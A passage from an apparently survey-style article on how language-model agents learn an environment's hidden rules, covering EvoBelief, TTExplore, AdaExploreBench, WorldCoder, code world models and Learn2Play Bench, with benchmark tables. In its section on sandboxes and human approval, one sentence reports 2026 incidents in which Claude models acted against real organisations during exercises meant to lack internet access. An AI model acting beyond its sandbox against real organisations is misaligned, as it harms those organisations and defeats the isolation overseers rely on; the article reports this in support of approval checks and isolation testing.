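These ALFWorld figures can't be fairly compared with WALL-E 2.0's 98%. WALL-E 2.0 practised for four rounds before its test. EvoBelief started with no rules and attempted each of the 134 tasks once, so its score includes the tasks it failed before it had learned anything. The language models and the surrounding software also differ. The software evidently matters a lot, since ReAct solved at most 50% of these tasks here but 71% in its original 2022 paper, with a much weaker model.

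### When the rules change without notice

A rule can become false after the agent learns it. EvoBelief tests this in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works, the blue one works for the first 20 episodes, and the green one works for the next 20. Nothing tells the agent about the switch.

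In the control family, MG-R, that is the only difficulty. In MG-C, the box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty. In MG-M, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent has to operate the door again with empty hands to open it. These are success rates with Claude Haiku 4.5, before and after the switch:

| System | MG-C | MG-M | MG-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rules | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 48% → 50% |
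| WorldEvolver | 0% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 20% → 27% |
| EvoBelief | 62% → 95% | 78% → 82% | 83% → 78% |

The near-zero scores in MG-C and MG-M are unsurprising, because solving those worlds takes a step the model doesn't predict and there is little time to find it. MG-R is the fairer comparison because an agent with no learned rules solves about half of its episodes, and EvoBelief still does much better. On MG-C and MG-M layouts that its developers had not used while building it, EvoBelief scored 70% overall, against 1% for the agent without learned rules. Renaming every colour and room did not reduce its performance.

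One MG-C run shows how the system revises a rule. In episode 5, an experiment established that the blue key opens the door. This rule did not account for whether the door was already open, so the system soon retired it and established a more precise version in episode 6. That version worked until episode 20. After it failed in two separate episodes, 21 and 22, the system discarded the old evidence and started experimenting again. The agent was succeeding again by episode 24, and in episode 26 the system established a rule for the green key.

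This kind of change is easy to detect because an action that used to work stops working. The opposite change, in which a failing action starts to work, could go unnoticed.

In MiniGrid, the success rate fell from 79% to 0.4% without experiments. Experiments helped even when the system never acted on the resulting rules, because an experiment that finds the right key and opens the door also completes much of the task. In a separate comparison, a version that ran experiments but didn't act on the rules solved 57% of episodes, while the full system solved 70%.

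*EvoBelief* reports that removing the commitment condition, so that the agent could use a rule after one supporting observation, made no clear difference (68% against 70%). MiniGrid is deterministic, so a single observation is quite reliable there.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for testing rules, from a study of business software. Its system, WorldAbduct, tests suspected rules in a fresh copy of the environment. In one case, incomplete feedback from the evaluator that scored the agent's work at first suggested that the software automatically raises an asset's cost above a threshold of $10,000. Tests below that amount overturned this explanation; the software actually alters the cost when the agent creates the record. Gao and colleagues checked the 54 facts that four models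 had collected this way and found that 49 were fully correct, five left out some of the conditions, and none was wrong. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, skipping the tests left task completion at 80% but lowered the share of runs that followed company policy from 95% to 85%, a difference of only two tasks in a test set of 20.

### Discovering a law by measurement

DiscoveryWorld is a simulated laboratory for testing whether agents can make scientific discoveries. In its Reactor Lab, the agent has to tune a reactor to within 2 Hz of a resonance frequency, which depends on some property of a crystal. It has to find out which property matters, work out the formula, and apply it to a new crystal. The agent has 320 actions, and EvoBelief can use up to 208 of them for experiments.

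Each task here is one long episode, so the requirement for several episodes can't apply. Instead, the system predicts the frequency for a crystal it didn't use to fit the formula, then tests that prediction without changing it. In one task, it found that the frequency was about 105 times the crystal's temperature, plus 96. For a crystal with a temperature reading of 17.81, the formula gives 1,966 Hz, and the reactor started at that setting.

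With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of the 12 normal tasks (83.3%) and 7 of the 12 harder ones (58.3%). ReAct, WorldEvolver and the benchmark's own agent, Hypothesizer, completed none. EvoBelief fits candidate formulas in code, which probably explains part of this large difference. A fairer baseline would be an agent with the same fitting program but no rules about when to trust the result. EvoBelief also struggled with randomness. In five of its seven failures, the relevant property was a radiation reading with random background noise.

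In a second set of tasks, the agent has to find which soil nutrients make a seed grow. EvoBelief completed 75% of the normal tasks and 83% of the harder ones, compared with 50% and 75% for the best baselines. These differences could be due to chance. An earlier version had completed none of its six trial tasks, partly because it discarded a correct rule when nothing grew, even though there may have been no seed in the soil. The revised system counts the absence of a plant as a counterexample only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough.

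### Other ways to explore

*Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) describes TTExplore, which uses a second model to work out hidden rules. The first model, called the actor, chooses actions in the style of ReAct. Every six steps, the second model, called the thinker, reads the full history so far, suggests a hidden rule that might explain the recent failures, and adds a new plan to the actor's context.

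With Qwen2.5-7B as the actor, a specially trained 7-billion-parameter thinker raised success from 69% to 90% in ALFWorld and from 33% to 66% in ScienceWorld. The system took about 1.4 times as long as ReAct, whereas taking the best of five attempts took five times as long. A thinker of the same size without this training lowered ALFWorld success to 57%, so the system requires training even though the actor can stay frozen.

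It's also unclear how much the thinker discovers during a task. Chen and colleagues trained it on tasks from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so its weights may already contain the rules of those environments. In three environments outside its training, results with this actor were mixed. Success rose from 38% to 50% in BabyAI, another grid world, but fell from 18% to 8% on a set of planning puzzles. Training rewarded the thinker whenever the actor made progress, even if the rule it suggested was false, and TTExplore has no separate step for testing rules.

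*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) measures exploration more directly. The agent sees cases from a field such as finance or healthcare, each described by eight numbers, and chooses one of four responses. A hidden rule determines how good each response is. For example, it might add up several of the numbers or require all of them to pass a threshold. Before each batch of eight cases, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see how every response would score. Partway through the 12 batches, the rule changes without notice. One of the relevant numbers stops mattering, another replaces it, and a third starts to have the opposite effect.

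In the table, an accuracy of 0 matches random choice and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how well the agent identified what had changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Different probes per episode | Change identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |

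Three smaller models scored below 21. Good models probe more than weak ones, but making a model probe more doesn't improve it. When the researchers required probes before every batch, the average number of probes rose from 34 to 54 and accuracy fell by two points. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) similarly found that naive exploration can hurt an agent's performance, although training the agent to explore helped.

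Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on average when the models could keep the cases they had already answered, which the benchmark normally removes from their context. This suggests that models can learn from good evidence but are poor at choosing which evidence to collect, though the study didn't measure the quality of the probes directly.

Among the six models that had learned something before the change, accuracy dropped by 27 points on average, and by the last two batches it was still between 7 and 19 points below its earlier level. Across all the models, the agent ended 36% of the eligible episodes describing the rule exactly as it had before the change. Models were better at noticing that a new number mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

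In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue that this weakness is built into current language model agents, which in their view explore at random. The paper reports no experiments. Raising the sampling temperature or trying many answers makes an agent's actions more varied, they write, but the agent still doesn't choose actions for what it could learn from them. They argue that a curious agent has to predict how the environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions, and retain what it learned after the context is gone. A fully open-ended agent would also choose its own questions.

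They support this with a finding from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026). In over 90% of attempts in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a frozen model learns during an episode, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its context. But they argue that the agent still isn't choosing its actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the context is cleared. To test whether an agent does choose actions in order to learn, they propose offering it two that are about equally useful for its task and seeing if it prefers the more informative one.

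EvoBelief might not pass, because although it predicts, updates and remembers, it runs its approved experiments in the order the questions come up and doesn't rank them by how much they would reveal. For an agent with a job to do, that may matter less than investigating only questions that affect a decision, as EvoBelief does, since an agent that investigated whatever it could learn most about might never finish the synthesis of X.

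### What an experiment costs

An experiment usually takes steps away from the task. It is worth running when

E[ max V(a | result) ] − max V(a) > c,

where V(a) is the expected value of action a, the maximum runs over the available actions, and c is the cost of the experiment. Suppose that heating X to 100 °C is worth 10 if X survives and nothing if it doesn't, and that a slower, cooler method is worth 6 either way. If X has a 50% chance of surviving, the best choice without an experiment is worth 6. A decisive experiment raises this to 8, so it is worth paying up to 2 for. If the chance is 95%, the experiment adds only 0.3. EvoBelief would allow both experiments so long as both results were plausible, because its condition asks only whether the answer could change the decision. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) goes further and reduces the agent's reward according to how much exploration it did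 before giving its answer.

*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) shows that an agent can learn more about its environment yet complete fewer tasks. The agent, built on GPT-4o mini, kept a list of beliefs about its environment and could use a step to check any one of them. In a simulation of software tools whose state keeps changing, 43% of its beliefs were correct at the end when it chose checks by their relevance to the task, compared with 31% when it checked at regular intervals. Changing how the agent chose its checks raised the share of correct beliefs to 49%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%.

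Waiting for more evidence also delays the use of true rules. Requiring four tests instead of two would catch more false rules, but if the situation a rule covers comes up in one task out of 20, the two extra tests take about 40 more tasks. Experiments can shorten the wait if the agent can create the situation itself.

Random failures make it harder to set the threshold. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) includes a log in which an agent tries the correct action and it fails by chance. EvoBelief would treat such a failure as a counterexample and might narrow or demote a true rule. Its developers acknowledge that random environments need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

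### When to use a sandbox or ask a person

Some experiments do damage that the agent can't repair. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those whose effects the agent can only compensate for, and those whose effects it can't repair. Better planning can't undo the damage from an irreversible action after the agent has taken it. The remedy is to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an order.

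Whether an action is reversible can also depend on luck. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes actions that the agent might be able to undo if things go well from actions that it can undo whatever happens, and asks what undoing would cost in the worst case. It suggests that an agent hand the decision to a person if it can't count on undoing the action at an acceptable cost. Applied to experiments, these distinctions suggest the following:

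| What the experiment does | Where to run it |
|---|---|
| Only reads information the agent may see | The real environment |
| Makes a change that the agent can always undo cheaply | The real environment, within a fixed budget |
| Makes a change whose side effects are unknown | A sandbox, meaning an isolated copy of the environment |
| Makes a permanent change, or affects other people | A sandbox first, then the real environment only with a person's approval |

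Sandboxes have limits. In WorldAbduct, each test took between 13 and 19 actions on average, which is easy in a copy of a database but might be impossible in a laboratory. A copy can also differ from the original or fall out of date, so a rule from the sandbox still needs checking against the first few real outcomes. Somebody also has to verify that the sandbox is isolated. In the 2026 incidents described earlier, Claude models acted against real organisations during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access.

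A successful experiment also doesn't establish permission, so unclear permission is a reason to ask even when the action is easy to reverse.

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of which row of the table applies. "I can undo this" is a prediction about the environment, and in an unfamiliar environment it may be as wrong as the belief that X is stable at 100 °C. The people who build the tools can better label the irreversible actions in advance and have the software block them until someone approves.

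## Writing the environment's rules as a complete program

WALL-E and its successors leave most predictions to a frozen language model and correct the ones it gets wrong. Alternatively, the model can write a program that simulates the whole environment, which the agent runs to get its predictions. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) write in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* that their language model "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation". The model's weights stay fixed, as in other forms of world alignment.

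Writing the rules as a complete program works very well in games with exact rules, because a planner can try thousands of moves inside the program before the agent makes one, but it works poorly for free-form text. A program can also reproduce everything in the agent's record and still lack a rule that matters later.

### Write, replay and repair

The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent acts, often at random to begin with, and records its transitions.
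2. A language model reads some of them, along with any written rules, and writes the transition function as code that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. A test program replays the recorded transitions through the function and compares each result with what really happened.
4. If any differ, the language model receives its code and the mismatches, and revises the code.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the function reproduces the whole record or the budget runs out.
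6. A search algorithm finds a plan inside the program, and the agent carries it out.

Suppose an agent faces a locked red door. It has failed to open the door with no key and succeeded with a red key. The language model might write:

```python
def next_state(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    if action == "open door" and state["door"] == "locked":
        if state["key_colour"] is not None:
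            new["door"] = "open"
    return new
```

This reproduces both transitions. In a later episode, the agent tries a blue key on the red door and the door stays locked. The replay now fails, because the function returns an open door. The language model sees the mismatch and changes the inner condition to

```python
        if state["key_colour"] == state["door_colour"]:
```

The test program then replays all three transitions, since a repair can break something that worked before.

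Repairs often go wrong, so WorldCoder keeps several versions of the program instead of always revising the latest. It tends to revise versions that reproduce more of the record or that the language model has revised less often.

### Learning the program while acting

WorldCoder used GPT-4 to write the code and learned as it acted. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, its only instruction was "win the game". It built a working program from its first 50 actions, whereas deep reinforcement learning took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, which had the same pretrained knowledge of Sokoban, solved only 15% of basic levels. Writing the program used about 400,000 tokens, or $15, after which the agent could act without calling the language model. WorldCoder couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes, which Tang, Key and Ellis attribute to the planner rather than the learned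 rules.

GPT-4 surely knew Sokoban's rules already, so the researchers added a pair of teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks one. WorldCoder learned the rules for the gates too.

If an agent has never earned a reward, a program in which nothing ever earns one fits its record perfectly but gives the planner nothing to aim for. WorldCoder therefore also requires *optimism*, meaning that under the program, at least one sequence of actions must reach the goal and earn a reward. For example, if the agent has to open a door and hasn't yet found the key, the language model might write a program in which touching the key earns a reward. That rule may be false, but the agent will go to the key when it plans with it.

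Tang, Key and Ellis prove that such an agent reaches its goal within

L × (K + 1)

actions, if the environment is deterministic, the planner is perfect and the true rules are among the candidate programs. L is the largest number of actions that the shortest route between any two states can take. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which, for each one, some candidate program gets that transition wrong and all the others right. Each time the agent follows a wrong program, it either reaches the goal or finds a new counterexample within L actions, and there can be at most K of these. With L = 30 and K = 10, the limit is 330 actions.

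The guarantee is weaker than it looks for a language like Python, because a program can treat any single situation as an exception. K is therefore roughly the number of different situations the agent could meet. Learning is fast in practice because language models tend to write short, general rules.

In ALFWorld, WorldCoder wrote more than 250 lines of code, including the rule that the agent can't take an object from a closed container. It needed about 20 exploratory steps to earn its first reward, and it never succeeded without optimism. These results aren't comparable with the ALFWorld scores in earlier sections because the researchers replaced the game's text with a list of facts about the state.

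### Searching inside the program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and the records of five matches played with random moves. The model wrote functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player sees, the rewards and the end of the game. A program turned the recorded transitions into tests, and the model revised its code until it passed them all or had used 500 calls.

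The planner was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position and runs more of them on moves that have done well so far. It ran 1,000 simulations before every move. If each simulation takes 20 steps, the planner needs 20,000 predictions per move. A Python function that takes 20 microseconds per prediction makes them in 0.4 seconds, while a language model that takes one second per prediction needs about five and a half hours. This speed is the main practical advantage over WALL-E, which looked only one action ahead in Mars and ALFWorld.

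The researchers tested the programs on 10,000 further transitions from games that the model hadn't seen. The table shows seven of the ten games. Generalised chess and Hand of war are new games, invented so that the model could not have seen code for them:

| Game | Recorded transitions reproduced (%) | Further transitions reproduced (%) | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four | 100 | 100 | 2 |
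| Generalised chess | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Backgammon | 100 | 99.9 | 17 |
| Leduc poker | 100 | 99.8 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 100 | 98.3 | 23 |
| Hand of war | 100 | 98.1 | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78 | 75 | 500 |

(For gin rummy, the paper's text gives 84% and 79%.) Lehrach and colleagues blame gin rummy's long, multi-stage scoring procedure.

The agents with programs beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games when Gemini chose its moves directly. Many of their wins were forfeits caused by Gemini's illegal moves, including all 200 at backgammon and 189 of 200 at generalised chess. Only three of the 200 wins at Connect four were forfeits, so the search did produce better play in that game.

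A plain search becomes slow when plans are long. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, which plans at two levels. The first planner works with abstract actions such as "push a box into a hole". The second uses the Python program to search for the moves that achieve each action. In one Sokoban level this cut planning time from 150 seconds to 0.4 seconds, though one level of a harder maze game still took more than seven minutes.

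The researchers compared TheoryCoder, which used GPT-4o to write its code, with OpenAI's o1 planning directly. Each had at most six calls per level.

| Game | Levels | Solved by o1 | Calls, o1 | Calls, TheoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baba Is You | 13 | 8 | 39 | 7 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 49 | 2 |
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 19 | 1 |

TheoryCoder has no failures in these results. It needed so few calls because a program from one level usually worked in the next. In Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules the player can change, the researchers also gave o1 the correct transition function and a high-level plan that would win, but it solved only one more level. The agents in Mars likewise planned badly even with the true rules in their prompt, a problem that a search algorithm avoids.

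The comparison favours TheoryCoder because people wrote its abstract actions for each game and the code that checks whether each action has succeeded. Its successor, TheoryCoder-2, has the language model write both, starting from a few toy examples. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) found that every system succeeded on the simplest levels, and that asking a language model for the plan used the fewest tokens there. Writing a program is worth the extra tokens when levels are hard or the agent will play many of them.

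GPT-4o needed four revisions to get one of TheoryCoder's repairs right. The repair was for a level of Baba Is You in which pushing a rock into "goop" destroys both. The first revision removed the rock but left the goop. The second removed the goop when the player's character touched it, and the third changed an unrelated rule about a flag.

### Programs that only rule out illegal actions

A program can be useful without predicting what an action does. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a function that checks whether a move is legal. If the function rejects a move, the model has to propose another. The function resembles WALL-E's failure rules, but it has to cover every move in the game, and the model revises it whenever it wrongly accepts or rejects a move.

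The finished programs allowed no illegal moves in test runs of 145 text games. Training took 14.5 rounds of revision on average, and 64 for chess. With its filter, Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

Lou and colleagues think writing a full transition function is unnecessary work for complex games where a simple strategy works. In 16 one-player games, they had Flash write the whole policy as code. These programs earned an average reward of 0.87, against 0.84 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and cost almost nothing to run. But such a program works only for the goal it was written for, while a planner can use a transition function for any goal.

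### A complete program or a few rules

| | Complete program | Language model with a few rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Predicts the full next state, and exactly if its rules are right | Often checks only success or failure, and relies on the model where no rule applies |
| Speed of planning | Thousands of simulated steps per decision | At least one call to the model per simulated step |
| Hidden state | Needs extra code to infer what the agent can't see | Can guess from common sense, helped by a record of what the agent has seen |
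| Chance | Needs explicit random events or estimated probabilities | The model can express doubt, but WALL-E's failure rules can't |
| Open-ended text | Rarely workable | Can produce a plausible reply or page |
| Effort per environment | High at the start, then low | Low at the start, but every decision needs model calls |

Hidden state and chance make the program harder to write. WorldCoder, one of the first systems, assumed that the agent sees the whole state and that nothing is random. For card games, Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write a second function, which guesses a history of hidden events that fits what the player has seen. Running that history through the game program should reproduce the player's observations, so a test can check the guess even if nobody reveals the cards. A history that passes is possible but not necessarily likely. When the training records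 left out the hidden cards, the guesses in a bargaining game passed all the tests on those records but only 67% of the tests on new games.

Chance is easy to handle in a game with visible dice. The program treats the roll as a move by an extra player, and the test replays the roll that occurred. Outside such games, the program has to estimate probabilities. *CASSANDRA* (2026) was built for random environments and models profit, for example, as random. When its developers compared it with WorldCoder, they could use WorldCoder only for the variables that weren't random. *One Life to Learn* (2025) instead splits the program into separate laws, each applying only in certain situations. It learned random dynamics in a version of Crafter that gives the agent a structured description of the state, so hidden state remains a separate problem.

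Open-ended text is the clearest limit, because a program can't list everything a player might say the way it can list the legal moves in chess. Lou and colleagues left out nine games in which players write free text, such as Mafia, and Lehrach and colleagues left such games to future work.

### Whether complete programs scale

Zhou and colleagues contrast WALL-E 2.0 with methods that build world models "entirely from scratch", and say theirs avoids heavy overhead. They argue that a language model already encodes most of how an environment works, so writing out all the rules repeats much of that knowledge, and the amount to write grows with the environment. None of the WALL-E experiments described earlier tests this argument against a complete program.

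Better coding models have weakened the cost argument against writing a complete program. In 2024, one Sokoban program cost about $15. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) spent about $2 on model calls for a series of experiments with small games. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to write a correct program for gin rummy, but models of late 2026 write much better code and would probably do better. Writing a program doesn't waste the model's prior knowledge either, since the model uses that knowledge to write the code.

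But coding skill can't supply facts that nobody has given the model. Aguilar Martín left one rule out of a game's description and gave GPT-5.4 models examples of play in which the rule applied. The models translated the written rules correctly but never worked out the missing one, however many examples they saw. WorldCoder did learn about its teleportation gates from experience, so some rules can be inferred this way. The rule Aguilar Martín left out decided who won when a game reached its move limit, which may be harder to infer than an effect the agent sees immediately.

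A program could model a shopping site's basket and checkout, but it would need the shop's catalogue to predict a page of search results. Zhou and colleagues' argument still holds for environments like this. A sensible compromise is to write code for the parts that follow exact rules and use a language model to predict the rest.

### Reproducing the record and still being wrong

The repaired door function reproduces all three recorded transitions, but a function that opens the door only if the key is red would also reproduce them. The two functions give different results for a blue key in a blue door. The agent has never tried that combination, so replaying the recorded transitions can't distinguish between them.

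Aguilar Martín measured how much such a gap can weaken play. The missing rule awarded the win to the player with more material when the game reached its move limit. It decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without the rule passed every replay test when the rule decided none of the sampled games. It was also correct on at least 98% of the states its planner visited. Yet with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, that planner scored 0.404 against the same planner using the true rules, while an equal opponent scored 0.495.

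If a random game triggers the rule with probability r, then N sampled games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The expected loss is

c × (1 − r)ᴺ,

where c is the cost of playing without the rule, here 0.091. With r = 2.5%, five games miss the rule 88% of the time and 100 games miss it 8% of the time. Lehrach and colleagues sampled only five games, but they also supplied the complete written rules, so a rule missing from the sample could still get into the program.

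Testing a program on held-out transitions, which the language model never sees while writing it, can reveal that the program fits only its record. The test exposes errors in a rare rule only if the transitions come from a different kind of play than the record. Lehrach and colleagues drew theirs from games that included strong players as well as random ones, which helps. Accuracy for Bargaining fell from 100% to 98.3% on this test.

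A program can score high on held-out transitions and still contain an error that loses games. The backgammon program scored 99.9%, but the agent using it won only 7% or 8% of its games against the same planner with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues don't trace the losses to a particular rule, so the cause could be something other than an error in the program. They also write that neither agent clearly won at any of the games with no hidden information, which doesn't match their table.

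Targeted play can find important errors that random play misses. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, and a faulty function for inferring its hidden state. The function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but it lost every game in which it was used. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

That planner had the true rules, which an agent in a new environment doesn't. The agent can instead have the language model write two different programs that both reproduce the record, then search for a situation in which they predict different outcomes and try it. In the door example, the agent would look for a blue door. Like WorldCoder and TheoryCoder, it can also keep checking the program against real outcomes as it works. But if the program wrongly predicts that an action will fail, the agent may never try that action and discover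 the error, as with WALL-E's rules.

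## Testing whether an agent learns an unfamiliar environment

An agent can score higher after practice without having learned its environment's rules. The model may have known the rules from pretraining, or the agent may have had more attempts, better tools or good luck. In *From Word to World*, GPT-5 completed 91% of ALFWorld's tasks without any learned rules. If a system that adds rules reaches 95% on ALFWorld, nearly all of its score could come from the model.

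Pretrained knowledge can also affect tests designed to exclude it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's older puzzles, which show a model coloured grids as arrays of numbers. The prompt didn't include the puzzles' name or the colour each number stood for, but Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included many such puzzles.

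### What a fair test has to control

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| New or counterintuitive rules | The model already knew the rules |
| New instances with the same rules | The agent memorised a winning sequence of actions |
| A run with no memory between episodes | Scores rose by luck, or because later episodes were easier |
| The same backbone | One agent simply had a better model |
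| Equal budgets | One agent had more attempts, actions or computation |

Counterintuitive rules are a stronger test than rules that are only new, because a model can often guess a new rule from common sense. The altered worlds in Mars, for example, have counterintuitive rules.

Researchers often leave out a comparison run in which the agent's memory is wiped after each episode. Suppose an agent's score rises from 30 to 50 over five episodes with memory, and from 30 to 45 without it. Memory then accounts for only 5 of the 20 points, and the other 15 came from easier episodes.

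### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), the benchmark that includes GemForge, applies most of these controls. Its 20 original text games have hidden rules that don't appear in existing games. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. The agent gets a goal and a list of valid actions, reads the result of each action, and receives a score at the end of the episode. Outcomes are deterministic, and the model's weights never change.

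Ten of the games repeat the same instance in every episode, so the agent can reuse a map or a recipe. The other ten are *re-shuffled*, meaning the visible situation changes while the rules stay the same. In Poisoner, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay fixed while the menu changes.

An agent plays five episodes of each of the 15 normal games and ten of each of the five hardest. The hard games count three times as much, which gives them half the total weight. Each agent goes through every game three times, starting each of these trials with no memory of the others. The researchers convert scores to percentages of a reference score, usually the best possible one. (The reference is only an estimate for four games, which carry a third of the weight.)

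They then calculate four measures:

- *Max* is the highest score in a trial, averaged over the three trials.
- *Mean* is the average score over all episodes.
- *Learning gain* is the average of the last k episodes minus the average of the first k. For a game with T episodes, k is T/2 rounded down, but never more than 3.
- *Learning slope* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

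Suppose an agent scores 20, 35, 30, 60 and 55 in five episodes. Here k is 2, so the learning gain is

(60 + 55)/2 − (20 + 35)/2 = 57.5 − 27.5 = +30.

Its max is 60, its mean is 40 and its slope is 9.5.

Any one of these measures can mislead. An agent that works out the rules during its first episode and scores 80 five times has a learning gain of zero. Max can overstate learning, because an agent that learns nothing still gets several chances at a lucky score. With no memory between episodes, an agent built on Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 but had a max of 54.7. Giving GPT-5 Mini a complete record of its earlier episodes, instead of no memory, raised its mean from 30.5 to 37.3 but left its max at 48.7.

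The runs without memory also show how noisy the learning gain is. When the same instance repeats, an agent that forgets everything can get better or worse only by chance. Claude Opus 5 had a gain of −4.0 in those games without memory, so a difference of four or five points between two agents is only weak evidence that one learns better than the other.

### Agents compared with people

The researchers compared eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness that lets a model run commands and keep files. They also paid college students to play, with 21 to 30 students per game. These are some of the results:

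| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Opus 5.5 has the highest max and mean of the models. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra in max and Qwen's lead in learning gain are both small enough to be chance.

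The best human peaked higher than any agent, but the "best human" score combines several people, because the researchers picked the student with the highest peak in each game. An agent's max is an average over three trials, without picking the best one. Taking the best of about 25 agent runs in each game would raise the agents' scores too. The average student did much worse than most of the models, and the best agents had higher means than even the selected students. I therefore don't think the four-point human lead is evidence that people learn these games better.

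*Learn2Play Bench* offers some evidence that people explore more than agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the action sequences of consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents built on Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and the agents 22%. But the students' 33% is based on only 39 drops, and some of the agents had no memory, so they would almost inevitably repeat themselves.

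Students didn't always keep investigating. In Model Auditor, the player tests a machine and then predicts its outputs. The two highest-scoring students ran 40 and 17 tests in their first episode and none in their last. One Opus 5 agent wrote a program to search for the machine's formula, then used algebra to check whether any other formula fitted the data. It scored 100 in each of its last two episodes.

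### The same rules in a new situation

If an agent improves only by memorising what worked, changing the instance should stop its progress. The researchers tested this by running the re-shuffled games again with the instance held fixed. The table gives the learning slope in each condition, over ten episodes:

| Agent | Same instance | New instances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
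| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved faster than any other OpenCode model when the instance stayed the same, but its slope fell by more than half when the instance changed. It would have ranked first in a test with fixed instances. The small changes in slope for Opus 5 and Qwen could be due to chance.

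The game SynergyCorp shows where the difference comes from. Objects on a boss's desk reveal which actions the boss likes. In their tenth episode, three agents met the same new bosses, with 30 actions each. Opus 5 used the objects on the desks, usually chose an effective action immediately, and scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used an action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

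Weaker agents sometimes remember what worked without knowing why. In one run of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three different episodes, although the king had rejected dishes in that position before. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then tested saltiness.

An agent can also learn a rule but fail to plan with it. In Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. One Opus 5 agent knew it couldn't put an actor next to a scholar, and guests with lanterns had to avoid the mirror room. But it placed the guests one at a time without looking ahead, and no safe room was left for the last actor. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests who were hardest to place. Its score rose from 100 to 115, though the guests were also different.

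Like the Mars agents that had the true rules, this agent had more information about its environment than its score suggests. A test of world alignment therefore needs to measure an agent's predictions separately from its task score, for example by asking it which placements will break a taboo. The researchers searched the logs for signs that agents had discovered the rules, but the criteria differed too much between games to combine the results into an overall score. AdaExploreBench comes closer to such a test by scoring how well an agent identifies a change in the environment's hidden rule.

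### Complete histories or distilled rules

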